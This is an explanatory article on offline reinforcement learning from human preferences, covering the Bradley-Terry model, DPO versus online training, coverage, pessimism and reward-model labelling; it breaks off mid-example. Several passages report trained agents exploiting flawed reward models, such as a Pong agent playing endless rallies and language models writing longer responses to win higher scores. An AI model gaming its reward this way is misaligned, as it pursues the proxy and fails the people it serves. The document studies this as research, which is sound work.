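# Offline reinforcement learning from preference data and binary reward labels

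## What does it mean to learn from recorded preferences?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying out actions during training. In the preference-based version, the record contains judgements instead of rewards. These judgements, usually made by people, are either that one stretch of behaviour is better than another or that a single answer is good or bad. Researchers have used such records to train simulated robots and language models.

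Human judgements are useful for training because for many tasks nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted, but most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. With feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

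### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents in its standard form. A state *s* describes the agent's situation, and an action *a* is what the agent does there. A policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and a clip is a short stretch of a trajectory. A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to every step.

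The return is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory or clip. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ^*t* of its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

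A language model fits the same scheme. It writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the trajectory as the finished output. The environment has no randomness, since the next state is always the old text with the chosen token added. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes a common convention in which the end-of-sequence token earns the score of the whole response, every other token earns zero, and rewards are not discounted. The return of a response is therefore its score.

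Some work instead treats the whole response as a single action, so the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025) describes both formulations as widely used. They give the same return when only the finished response earns a reward, but they differ in how finely an algorithm can assign credit. A judgement on a whole response does not help much with finer credit assignment, because it does not identify which sentence earned the praise.

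### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from judgements to rewards, one needs an assumption about how judges choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write *R*(τ) for the return of a trajectory or clip τ. The model sets the chance that a judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ at

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

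If the returns are equal, the chance that τ₁ is preferred is 50%. If τ₁'s return is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

The formula uses only the difference between returns. Adding 10 to every return changes no prediction, so comparisons alone cannot reveal whether both items were excellent or both were dreadful. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), they had to pick a zero point by hand, so they shifted the scores to make responses written by their human labellers average zero.

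The scale of returns depends on how consistent the judges are. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. As a rough calculation, if every pair had the same return difference and labellers chose independently, each would have picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a return difference of roughly 1.6. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) makes this scale explicit by dividing returns by a temperature. A low temperature describes a judge who almost always picks the higher return.

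The model is a crude theory of human judgement. Christiano and colleagues summed rewards over a clip without discounting, which assumes that judges do not care when in the clip something happens. The formula also implies that mistakes vanish as the difference in returns grows, but people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so they added a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes a weaker assumption, that a higher return makes a win more likely, without needing to know the exact curve.

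### Two things called "binary"

Comparisons and good-or-bad marks are both binary, but a comparison records which of two items won, while a mark applies to a single item.

If two answers to a medical question both invent a dosage, a judge who has to compare them will still pick a winner, perhaps the one with the less dangerous figure. A judge who marks each one good or bad will mark both bad. If two summaries of the same article are both excellent, the first judge must still pick a loser, while the second will mark both good. We can infer a comparison from two marks whenever they differ, but we can't infer the marks from a comparison without a further assumption.

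The notation can be confusing because 1 and −1 sometimes label a pair of clips and sometimes a single step. Yang and colleagues record a comparison as 1 if the judge preferred the first clip, −1 if the judge preferred the second, and 0 for a tie. Xu and colleagues label every step of a preferred clip +1 and every step of a rejected clip −1, a method they call binary reward labelling.

Recorded comparisons are also noisier than they look. Xu and colleagues model the comparison for each pair as a single random draw. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the returns in a pair differ by 1, the option with the lower return is recorded as preferred 27% of the time, and the record doesn't show which pairs these are.

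Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about single responses, such as whether the response made something up or failed to follow the instruction. The researchers used the rankings to train the reward model, a function that predicts a reward for any response, and used the yes-or-no answers for evaluation.

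### Four settings

"Offline" can describe several different arrangements, depending on what the learner may still ask for once training has begun.

| Setting | Trajectories shown to the judge | Judgements | Behaviour the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly offline | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| New judgements on old trajectories | Recorded | Requested during training | Recorded |
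| Old judgements, fresh samples | Recorded | Recorded | Newly generated |
| Everything fresh | Newly generated | Requested during training | Newly generated |

Xu and colleagues work in the strictly offline setting, where the learner receives only a file of judged pairs. In Yang and colleagues' setting, the learner has a large pool of trajectories without judgements, plus comparisons of some clips from that pool. The usual approach there is to fit a reward model to the comparisons, use it to assign a reward to every step in the pool, and run an ordinary offline algorithm on the labelled data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as commonly used for language models, is also strictly offline, but it doesn't train a separate reward model.

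*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes a method that keeps the trajectories fixed while a person answers new questions about them. The program fits several reward models, searches the recorded clips for pairs on which the models disagree, and shows those pairs to the person. In one demonstration, the recorded clips showed a simulated robot moving between random points, and the person wanted it to circle counter-clockwise. The trained policy did so, even though no recorded clip contained a complete circle. The main attraction of this approach is that an untested policy never has to run on a real machine.

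Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual pipeline for language models, combines old judgements with fresh samples. Ouyang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate responses that people had written. They then collected rankings of model outputs and fitted a reward model to those rankings. In the last stage, the language model generated new responses, the reward model scored each one in place of a human judge, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to score higher.

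This arrangement makes sense for text because the "environment" only appends tokens, so generating new trajectories requires only computing time, while human judgments are scarce. The difficulty of offline learning moves to the reward model, which has to score responses unlike any that people judged.

Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the last two stages indefinitely, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's outputs each time, although most of their own comparisons came from earlier, imitation-trained models. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also presents this as an option. The more often a developer collects new comparisons, the closer the pipeline comes to fully online learning. Christiano and colleagues worked online from the start, with the agent acting, people comparing its latest clips, and the reward model updating all at the same time.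 They found that fresh feedback improved results and stopped the agent from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

Another pair of terms is independent of these four. Zhao and colleagues call learning "on-policy" when the model trains on its own current output and "off-policy" when the trajectories come from elsewhere. By this definition, the InstructGPT pipeline is on-policy even though its human judgements are months old. If one author calls such a pipeline online and another calls it offline, they may still agree about how it works.

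### Why offline learning is hard

A learner cannot discover good behaviour that the record never shows. Levine and colleagues set this limit aside because no algorithm can fix it, and concentrate on a subtler problem called distributional shift. To improve on the recorded behaviour, a policy has to act differently from it. This leads to new states, where the learner has no data to support its predictions.

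Levine and colleagues show that mistakes can build up quickly even when the data give the correct action for every recorded state and the policy only has to imitate. Let ε be the policy's error rate on states like the recorded ones, and *H* the number of steps in a trajectory. The best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as *H*²ε. If the learner could also get correct actions for the states that its own policy reaches, the bound would grow as *H*ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, those terms are 10 mistakes and 0.1. These are worst cases, but the gap has a general cause, which is that a mistake can take the policy to unfamiliar states, where it is more likely to make another.

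Many algorithms learn a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. For actions missing from the data, *Q* is a guess, and some guesses will be too high. A policy that seeks high reward by picking the action with the highest *Q* will tend to pick these overestimated actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an online agent corrects such errors by trying the action and observing the result, which an offline agent cannot do.

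How serious this is depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that a candidate policy would visit. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means assuming that value is low where the data are thin. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains this with a choice among slot machines. Suppose payouts lie between 0 and 1, and the record holds 1,000 plays of machine A with an average of 0.70 and two plays of machine B with an average of 0.90. A learner that picks the highest average chooses B. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the confidence intervals and chooses A. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of quantities with a known range, gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.66 for A, while the interval for B covers the whole range from 0 to 1 because there are only two plays.

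Pessimism greatly weakens the requirements on the data. A learner that picks the option with the highest average needs enough data on every option, because any thinly sampled one might look good by luck. Jiang and Xie call this requirement all-policy coverage. A pessimistic learner falls short of the best option by at most its uncertainty about that option, so it only needs good data on a single good policy. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves a similar result, that pessimism removes the spurious link between thin data and attractive estimates. The drawback of pessimism is that the learner passes over machine B even if B is better, whereas an online learner would play B a few more times.

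In language-model training, pessimism is usually a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before this stage of training. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted such a penalty from the reward to keep the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward model. Xu and colleagues consider this a weak form of pessimism and argue that researchers in offline reinforcement learning have since developed more efficient forms.

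### Two recurring algorithms

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, builds pessimism into the value function. While fitting *Q* to the data, it also lowers *Q* for actions the current policy is likely to take and raises it for recorded actions. If this adjustment is strong enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Kumar and colleagues reported final returns often two to five times those of earlier offline methods.

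*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns without evaluating unrecorded actions. It learns a value *V*(*s*) for each state from the *Q*-values of recorded actions, using an asymmetric squared error. With the asymmetry parameter set to 0.9, an action whose *Q*-value exceeds the current estimate gets nine times the weight of one that falls short by the same amount, so *V* settles near the value of the better recorded actions. The algorithm then fits *Q*(*s*, *a*) to *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′), where *s*′ is the next state. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose *Q* exceeds *V*. Because these updates carry value from later states back to earlier ones, IQL can combine good parts of mediocre trajectories into a better trajectory.

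Both algorithms need the number *r*(*s*, *a*) at every recorded step. A comparison supplies one outcome for two entire clips.

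## What is lost when no new data can be collected?

When data collection stops, the learner may receive no new judgements but still be able to generate new behaviour, or it may have to train entirely on behaviour recorded earlier. Experiments on Atari games and simulated robots show the harm from losing new judgements. Most of the evidence on losing new behaviour comes from language models.

### Judgements that stop too early

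When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with their usual online method, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and they collected the rest less and less frequently as the agent improved. On the Atari games, they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels, so new comparisons replaced old ones.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested what happens when all the comparisons are collected at the start of training. The agent could keep playing, but its reward model received no further judgements. The results were poor. Careless human judges can't explain this, because the judgements came from a program that knew the true score and always preferred the clip with the higher reward. The program judged about 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing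 points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

Christiano and colleagues argue that an agent visits different states as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained player often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so early clips presumably provide much more evidence that missing is bad than that scoring is good. An agent that maximises this partial reward gains nothing by ending a rally. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

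Clips of random play are about the worst data to start from, though. A language model can already write sensible responses before preference training, and the recorded responses may look a lot like its own, so it wasn't obvious that the problem would be as serious for language models.

### The same comparisons used in two ways

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test with language models to see whether generating fresh responses during training helps if the human judgements stay the same.

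The online learner here gets its scores from a model fitted to the same comparisons that the offline learner uses, so it receives no additional information about what people want. An ordinary online agent, by contrast, can check its guesses against true rewards.

Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons. This "golden" model replaced the human judges and relabelled all the recorded pairs. The offline learner, a language model with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online learner, Tang and colleagues fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs. The online learner wrote two responses to each prompt, the smaller model picked the winner, and the learner trained on the labelled pair. Both learners used IPO, a loss function closely related to DPO that raises the probability of the winning response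 relative to the losing one.

A policy can improve its score by moving far from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far. They measured the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of the ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the starting policy's, averaged over responses drawn from the new policy. They then used the golden model to judge each policy against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

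The online learner did better on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and a higher best win rate. The gap was widest on summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner, so poor tuning of the offline learner is unlikely to explain the gap. Both learners eventually got worse as they moved further from their starting point, as expected when training against an imperfect proxy for the golden judge.

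A policy trained in this way can also judge which of two responses is better, by checking which has gained more probability relative to the starting model. The offline policies picked the right winner in 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs. The online policies were right slightly less than half the time, yet they wrote better responses. Accuracy on the recorded pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well a model writes.

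Training on better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues replaced the original pairs with much better responses from the finished online policy and had the golden model label them. The offline learner ended up only slightly better than the starting model. It did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Offline training seems to benefit more from responses the learner might have written than from excellent ones it would almost never produce.

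### How fresh must the responses be?

The models in that experiment are small by current standards, and the comparison had only two main settings. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested intermediate settings in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and varied the number of training updates, *s*, between refreshes of the model copy that writes the responses. With *s* = 1, every response comes from the latest model, while with *s* = 100, responses may come from a model up to 100 updates old. In offline DPO the copy never changes, so every response comes from the starting model.

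They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against a reference answer. Each DPO training pair had one correct and one incorrect response, so prompts with all correct or all incorrect responses were skipped. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two tests of open-ended responses, AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o).

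| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, *s* = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
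| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO is worth doing, since it achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and a little under half on AlpacaEval. The rest of the improvement needed fresher responses. On mathematics, refreshing them every 100 updates (*s* = 100) worked as well as refreshing them after every update. On open-ended requests, *s* = 100 made training unstable, and judging by the Arena-Hard scores, even *s* = 10 may have hurt performance. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, with each ahead on some tests, so the choice between them mattered less than whether the responses came from a recent model.

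These experiments favor online training more than the one by Tang and colleagues does, because an answer checker correctly labels every new solution and so adds new information. Someone with only a fixed dataset of human judgments has no such checker and must rely on a reward model to score any new response.

Fresh responses also give a policy more chances to exploit a flawed scorer. Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses to open-ended requests grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. They had to correct for this when choosing which version of the model to keep. Online training only on open-ended requests also cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

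### Responses that nobody compared

Why should fresh responses help if they bring no new human judgements? One explanation is coverage. A small example shows the problem.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The data compare only A with B, and A always wins. For each such pair, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

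where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. Since the reference policy gives A and B the same probability, the loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B). With β = 1, two very different policies do almost equally well.

| Policy | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | DPO loss | KL from reference |
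|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 99 | 0.01005 | 0.51 |
| Second policy | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 100 | 0.00995 | 1.21 |

The first policy has learned, as intended, to write A where it used to write B. The second policy writes C nine times out of ten, although nobody has ever judged C, which might be excellent or terrible. DPO's loss is still slightly lower for the second policy, because C does not appear in the formula.

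An online learner would detect the change quickly, since about 90% of its fresh responses would be C. A KL penalty estimated from those responses would then pull it back towards the reference policy, without any judgement of C. The learner could still end up at the second policy if its reward model made a large enough mistake. With a penalty of strength 1, the reward model would have to score C about 2.9 points above A, which under the Bradley-Terry model amounts to predicting that C beats A about 95% of the time.

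*The Importance of Online Data* (Song and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general argument. DPO and IPO need recorded comparisons with broader coverage than online methods do, because without it they can't reliably keep the policy close to the reference. Consistent with the standard account, DPO's loss penalizes leaving the reference policy on responses in the data, but the example shows how little it may restrain the policy elsewhere.

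Tang and colleagues found a similar shift in practice. The probability of the winning responses in their recorded pairs fell during training, most sharply for the offline learners. These learners often reduced the loss by making winning responses less likely and losing responses even less likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so the lost probability must have gone to responses outside the recorded pairs, as it goes to C in the example. Those responses need not be bad, and the offline policies did improve on their starting point, but the comparisons provide no direct evidence about the quality of responses outside the pairs.

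If missing coverage is the problem, a penalty computed on fresh responses should help, even with no new judgements. HyPO, proposed by Song and colleagues, applies the DPO loss to recorded pairs and estimates the KL penalty from the policy's current responses. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared it with ordinary DPO on two starting models and two datasets. For Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HyPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 14.2% to 18.1% on one dataset and from 14.7% to 18.2% on the other. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the win rate from 24.8% to 27.2% on one dataset, while both methods scored 27.9% on the other. So the penalty often helps, but how much depends on the model and the data.

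### Does coverage explain the whole gap?

Tang and colleagues also tested coverage by saving every pair the online learner had generated and training an offline learner on them. When the offline learner received the pairs in their original order, it reproduced the online run, as expected, because it made the same updates from the same starting point. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the offline learner did hardly any better than it had with the original offline dataset, even though the shuffled data contained the same responses and judgements as the online run.

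This result counts against a simple version of the coverage explanation, in which online training works because it produces a more varied set of responses. The order of the data also mattered, although mild shuffling did no harm. A learner that trains on shuffled data will often see pairs from a much later policy, which it is unlikely to generate at that point, or from an early policy that it no longer resembles.

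The shuffled pairs did bring the offline learner close to the online one on the chat dataset, and also when Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with one that only imitates the winner of each pair. With larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank on two of three datasets. The gap between online training and training on the original pairs also shrank, but more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference in large models than in the small ones used for most of the tests.

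*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why the order should matter. In its analysis, coverage changes during training. Suppose an ideal policy would often write a certain kind of response, but the starting model writes it only 1% of the time. A batch of 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 responses, will contain about 20 examples. If training on that batch raises the share to 10%, the next batch will contain about 200, and the learner can judge such responses much more precisely. An offline learner that keeps drawing from the starting model gets only about 20 more each time.

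Kim and colleagues prove that this improvement continues from round to round if the batches are large enough, and that an offline learner can need far more comparisons to reach high precision. The proof assumes a simplified class of policies and a judge who answers new comparisons according to the true preferences. If a reward model replaces the judge, the policy converges to the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. The theorem therefore mainly shows the value of new judgements on new responses, and it doesn't fully explain why online training helps when all the judgements are old.

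Their experiments did use reward models as judges. In a summarisation task, they compared five rounds of DPO on fresh responses with five passes over the responses from the first round. Performance declined after the first pass over the old responses but kept improving with fresh ones. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with an AlpacaEval win rate of 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%, while online DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. The advantage of fresh data on this benchmark was moderate and took more than one round to appear.

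### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why online training should make a difference when it adds no human information. They prove that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising it leads to the same policy as training directly on the comparisons. Among other things, optimisation must be perfect and, most importantly, the reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of reward functions. Since the two methods give different results in practice, at least one of the conditions must fail in a way that matters.

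They then looked for the difference in a summarisation task. The policy and the reward model started from the same trained network and used the same comparisons, with one extra layer on the reward model to produce a score. Online and offline training both used DPO. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair. Online DPO still performed better than offline DPO. It even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons, so offline training had evidently not extracted everything useful from them.

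Swamy and colleagues think coverage explains only part of the gap between online and offline methods. They point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO, as in HyPO, does not make it match fully online methods. SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. In their experiments, a gap remained even though the online and offline versions used the same form of regularisation.

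Their preferred explanation is that judging is often simpler to learn than writing. In their maze example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A modest number of examples may be enough to learn the rule for judging. A learner with limited data may therefore learn a good judge even when it couldn't have learned a good walker directly. It can then use computation to search for a path that satisfies the judge.

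On this account, a reward model fitted to limited data tends to be simple. Online training then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies, including strange ones that happen to fit the comparisons. Both use the same information, but online training adds an apparently useful assumption about people's preferences.

Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't require the policy's full capacity. Separate reward models also predicted the winners of held-out comparisons better than DPO-trained policies did. When Swamy and colleagues gave the online learner nearly three times as many prompts, with the same reward model, it hardly improved. This makes it less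 likely that online training does better simply because more samples make the optimisation easier.

The most direct tests used tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. In one, the model summarised each text in two words, and a round of online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point. The other test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A judge would have to know the reference summary for each text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online DPO brought no improvement here, but another pass of offline DPO brought a little, so there was still room to improve.

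These predictions were good ones and were confirmed, but they don't rule out coverage. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so recorded pairs cover much more of what a policy might write, and coverage would also explain the smaller gap. The ROUGE-L result may have an even simpler explanation: a reward model without the reference summaries is inaccurate, so online training against it is useless. Swamy and colleagues would probably agree, since they think online training helps only when the data are enough to learn a good reward model. But the experiment alone can't show that simplicity is what matters.

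The two explanations can both be true. In the A, B, C example, a reward model can help with C only if it has learned something general from A and B, such as that people prefer accurate answers. The model is more likely to have learned this if judging is simple. The penalty on fresh responses is useful in either case because it limits the damage when the reward model is wrong.

### When recorded responses do well

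The size of the gap also depends on the task. Li and Khashabi trained models with DPO on two sets of responses to the same prompts. One set came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts with responses from many language models. The starting model wrote the other set. The same reward model labelled the winners in both.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's own responses gave a higher win rate than other models' responses on objective tasks, by 5.7 percentage points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding. Their win rate was lower on creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the two sources were almost equal, at 27.3% for the model's own responses and 27.9% for the others.

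Li and Khashabi call the model's own responses "on-policy", but the starting model generated them all before training, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline DPO. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the recorded responses' source. It doesn't contradict Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that refreshing responses during training brings large gains on both open-ended requests and mathematics.

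A likely reason for the split is variety. A model's responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, while other models may offer a style or an idea it would rarely produce. This variety is valuable in story writing, where many different responses can be good. On a mathematics problem, the model may learn more from feedback on which of its own attempts were wrong.

Li and Khashabi also drew half of the pairs from each source, without increasing the total. With UltraFeedback, Llama reached 29.4% on AlpacaEval with the mixture, compared with 27.9% with the better single source, and Tulu reached 20.6%, compared with 15.2%. The mixture also beat HyPO on both models and both datasets. Someone who has a file of other models' responses can therefore get better results than the file alone would give by having a reward model or human judges label some additional responses from the starting model.

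Fresh responses may also matter less early in training than later. In one experiment by Swamy and colleagues, the starting model had written all the recorded responses. Online DPO from that model did about as well as offline DPO, which is unsurprising because both learned from the same kind of response. But running online DPO on the policy that offline DPO had produced improved that policy further. The chat experiment by Kim and colleagues showed a similar pattern, and online DPO led only from the second round. Recorded responses from the starting model go out of date as training changes the policy.

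### New questions about old trajectories

In the middle setting, the trajectories are fixed but a person can still answer new questions about them. This avoids one problem from the 2017 test, because the learner doesn't have to rely on comparisons chosen before training. It can query the person about the trajectories that would help it most.

Shin and colleagues' method selects questions about clips on which several reward models disagree. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes questions, because the models may disagree about parts of the environment that no good policy would visit, and settling such a disagreement doesn't improve the policy.

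OPRIDE therefore looks for disagreements about value, meaning how much reward the agent can expect in the long run. It fits several reward models to resampled versions of the comparisons collected so far. For each reward model, it trains a value function on the recorded trajectories with an offline algorithm such as IQL. It then searches for two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, and two value functions, *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ, that make this quantity as large as possible:

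$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|$$

Suppose that one value function gives the two trajectories values of 10 and 4, and the other gives them 5 and 8. The quantity is |5 − (−4)| = 9. The functions rank the trajectories differently, so a person's answer will be evidence against one of them. Now suppose that the second function gives 15 and 9 instead. Both values are 5 higher than the first function's, so the quantity is 0 and OPRIDE won't query this pair. This is sensible because both functions put the first trajectory ahead by 6, and a comparison depends only on that difference. After each answer, OPRIDE updates the reward models and value functions and chooses another pair.

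Once the questions are finished, OPRIDE labels the recorded steps with the average of the reward models and trains the policy offline in the usual way. With so few answers, some of these reward labels will be badly wrong, and the policy may learn to favor actions whose labels are too high. To limit this, OPRIDE uses a smaller discount factor γ wherever the value estimates vary most. If γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, for instance, a reward 20 steps ahead counts for 12% of its value instead of 82%. Uncertain estimates of distant reward then have less influence, which is a form of pessimism.

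Yang, Hu and colleagues report that OPRIDE achieved strong results with as few as ten questions on tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm. They also report that it needed significantly fewer questions than earlier methods across tasks that included AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. Christiano and colleagues used far more, 700 comparisons for each robot task, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The tasks differ, and OPRIDE begins with a large pool of recorded behaviour, while Christiano and colleagues' agents had to discover good behaviour for themselves.

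How much such questions help depends on which responses are in the pool. If the pool contains response C from the earlier example, the learner can ask a person to compare it with A. If it doesn't, the learner can't find out whether C is good by asking questions and has to fall back on pessimism.

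## How does a fitted reward model turn comparisons into reward labels?

IQL and CQL need a reward for each step. The standard way to get these rewards is to fit a reward model to the comparisons and use its predictions as reward labels.

### Fitting, labelling and training

The reward model is usually a small neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number, $\hat r(s,a)$. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives a predicted return, $\hat R(\tau)$. Researchers train the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss:

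$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\hat R(\tau_i^{+})-\hat R(\tau_i^{-})\right),\qquad \hat R(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\hat r(s,a)$$

Here τᵢ⁺ is the preferred clip in pair *i*, τᵢ⁻ is the rejected clip, *N* is the number of pairs and σ is the logistic function. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the model predicts a return 1 higher for the preferred clip than for the rejected clip, and 1.31 if it predicts a return 1 lower. A tie can count as half a win for each clip, which moves the two predicted returns closer together.

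The trained network then labels every step in the record with a reward, including steps from trajectories that nobody judged. An offline algorithm such as IQL trains a policy on these steps as though the environment had supplied the rewards.

Collecting the comparisons can take very little human time. For *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) themselves made 100 to 1,000 comparisons for each dataset. Most datasets took them ten minutes or less, and the slowest took one to two hours.

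This approach also keeps reward fitting separate from policy learning. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) presents a pessimistic offline algorithm with a performance guarantee. Adapting it to preferences only requires replacing squared error with the logistic loss when fitting the reward, and the policy-learning part stays the same. The drawback is that an ordinary offline algorithm treats every reward label as correct, however little support it has in the comparisons.

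### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding a constant *c* to the reward for every step adds *kc* to the return of every clip of length *k*. If both clips in a pair have the same length, the difference between their returns doesn't change, so the loss doesn't either. But whole trajectories can differ in length, because episodes in many tasks can end early.

Suppose that a robot can finish a job in 2 steps and earn 1 per step, or dawdle for 10 steps and earn 0.1 per step. Without discounting, the returns are:

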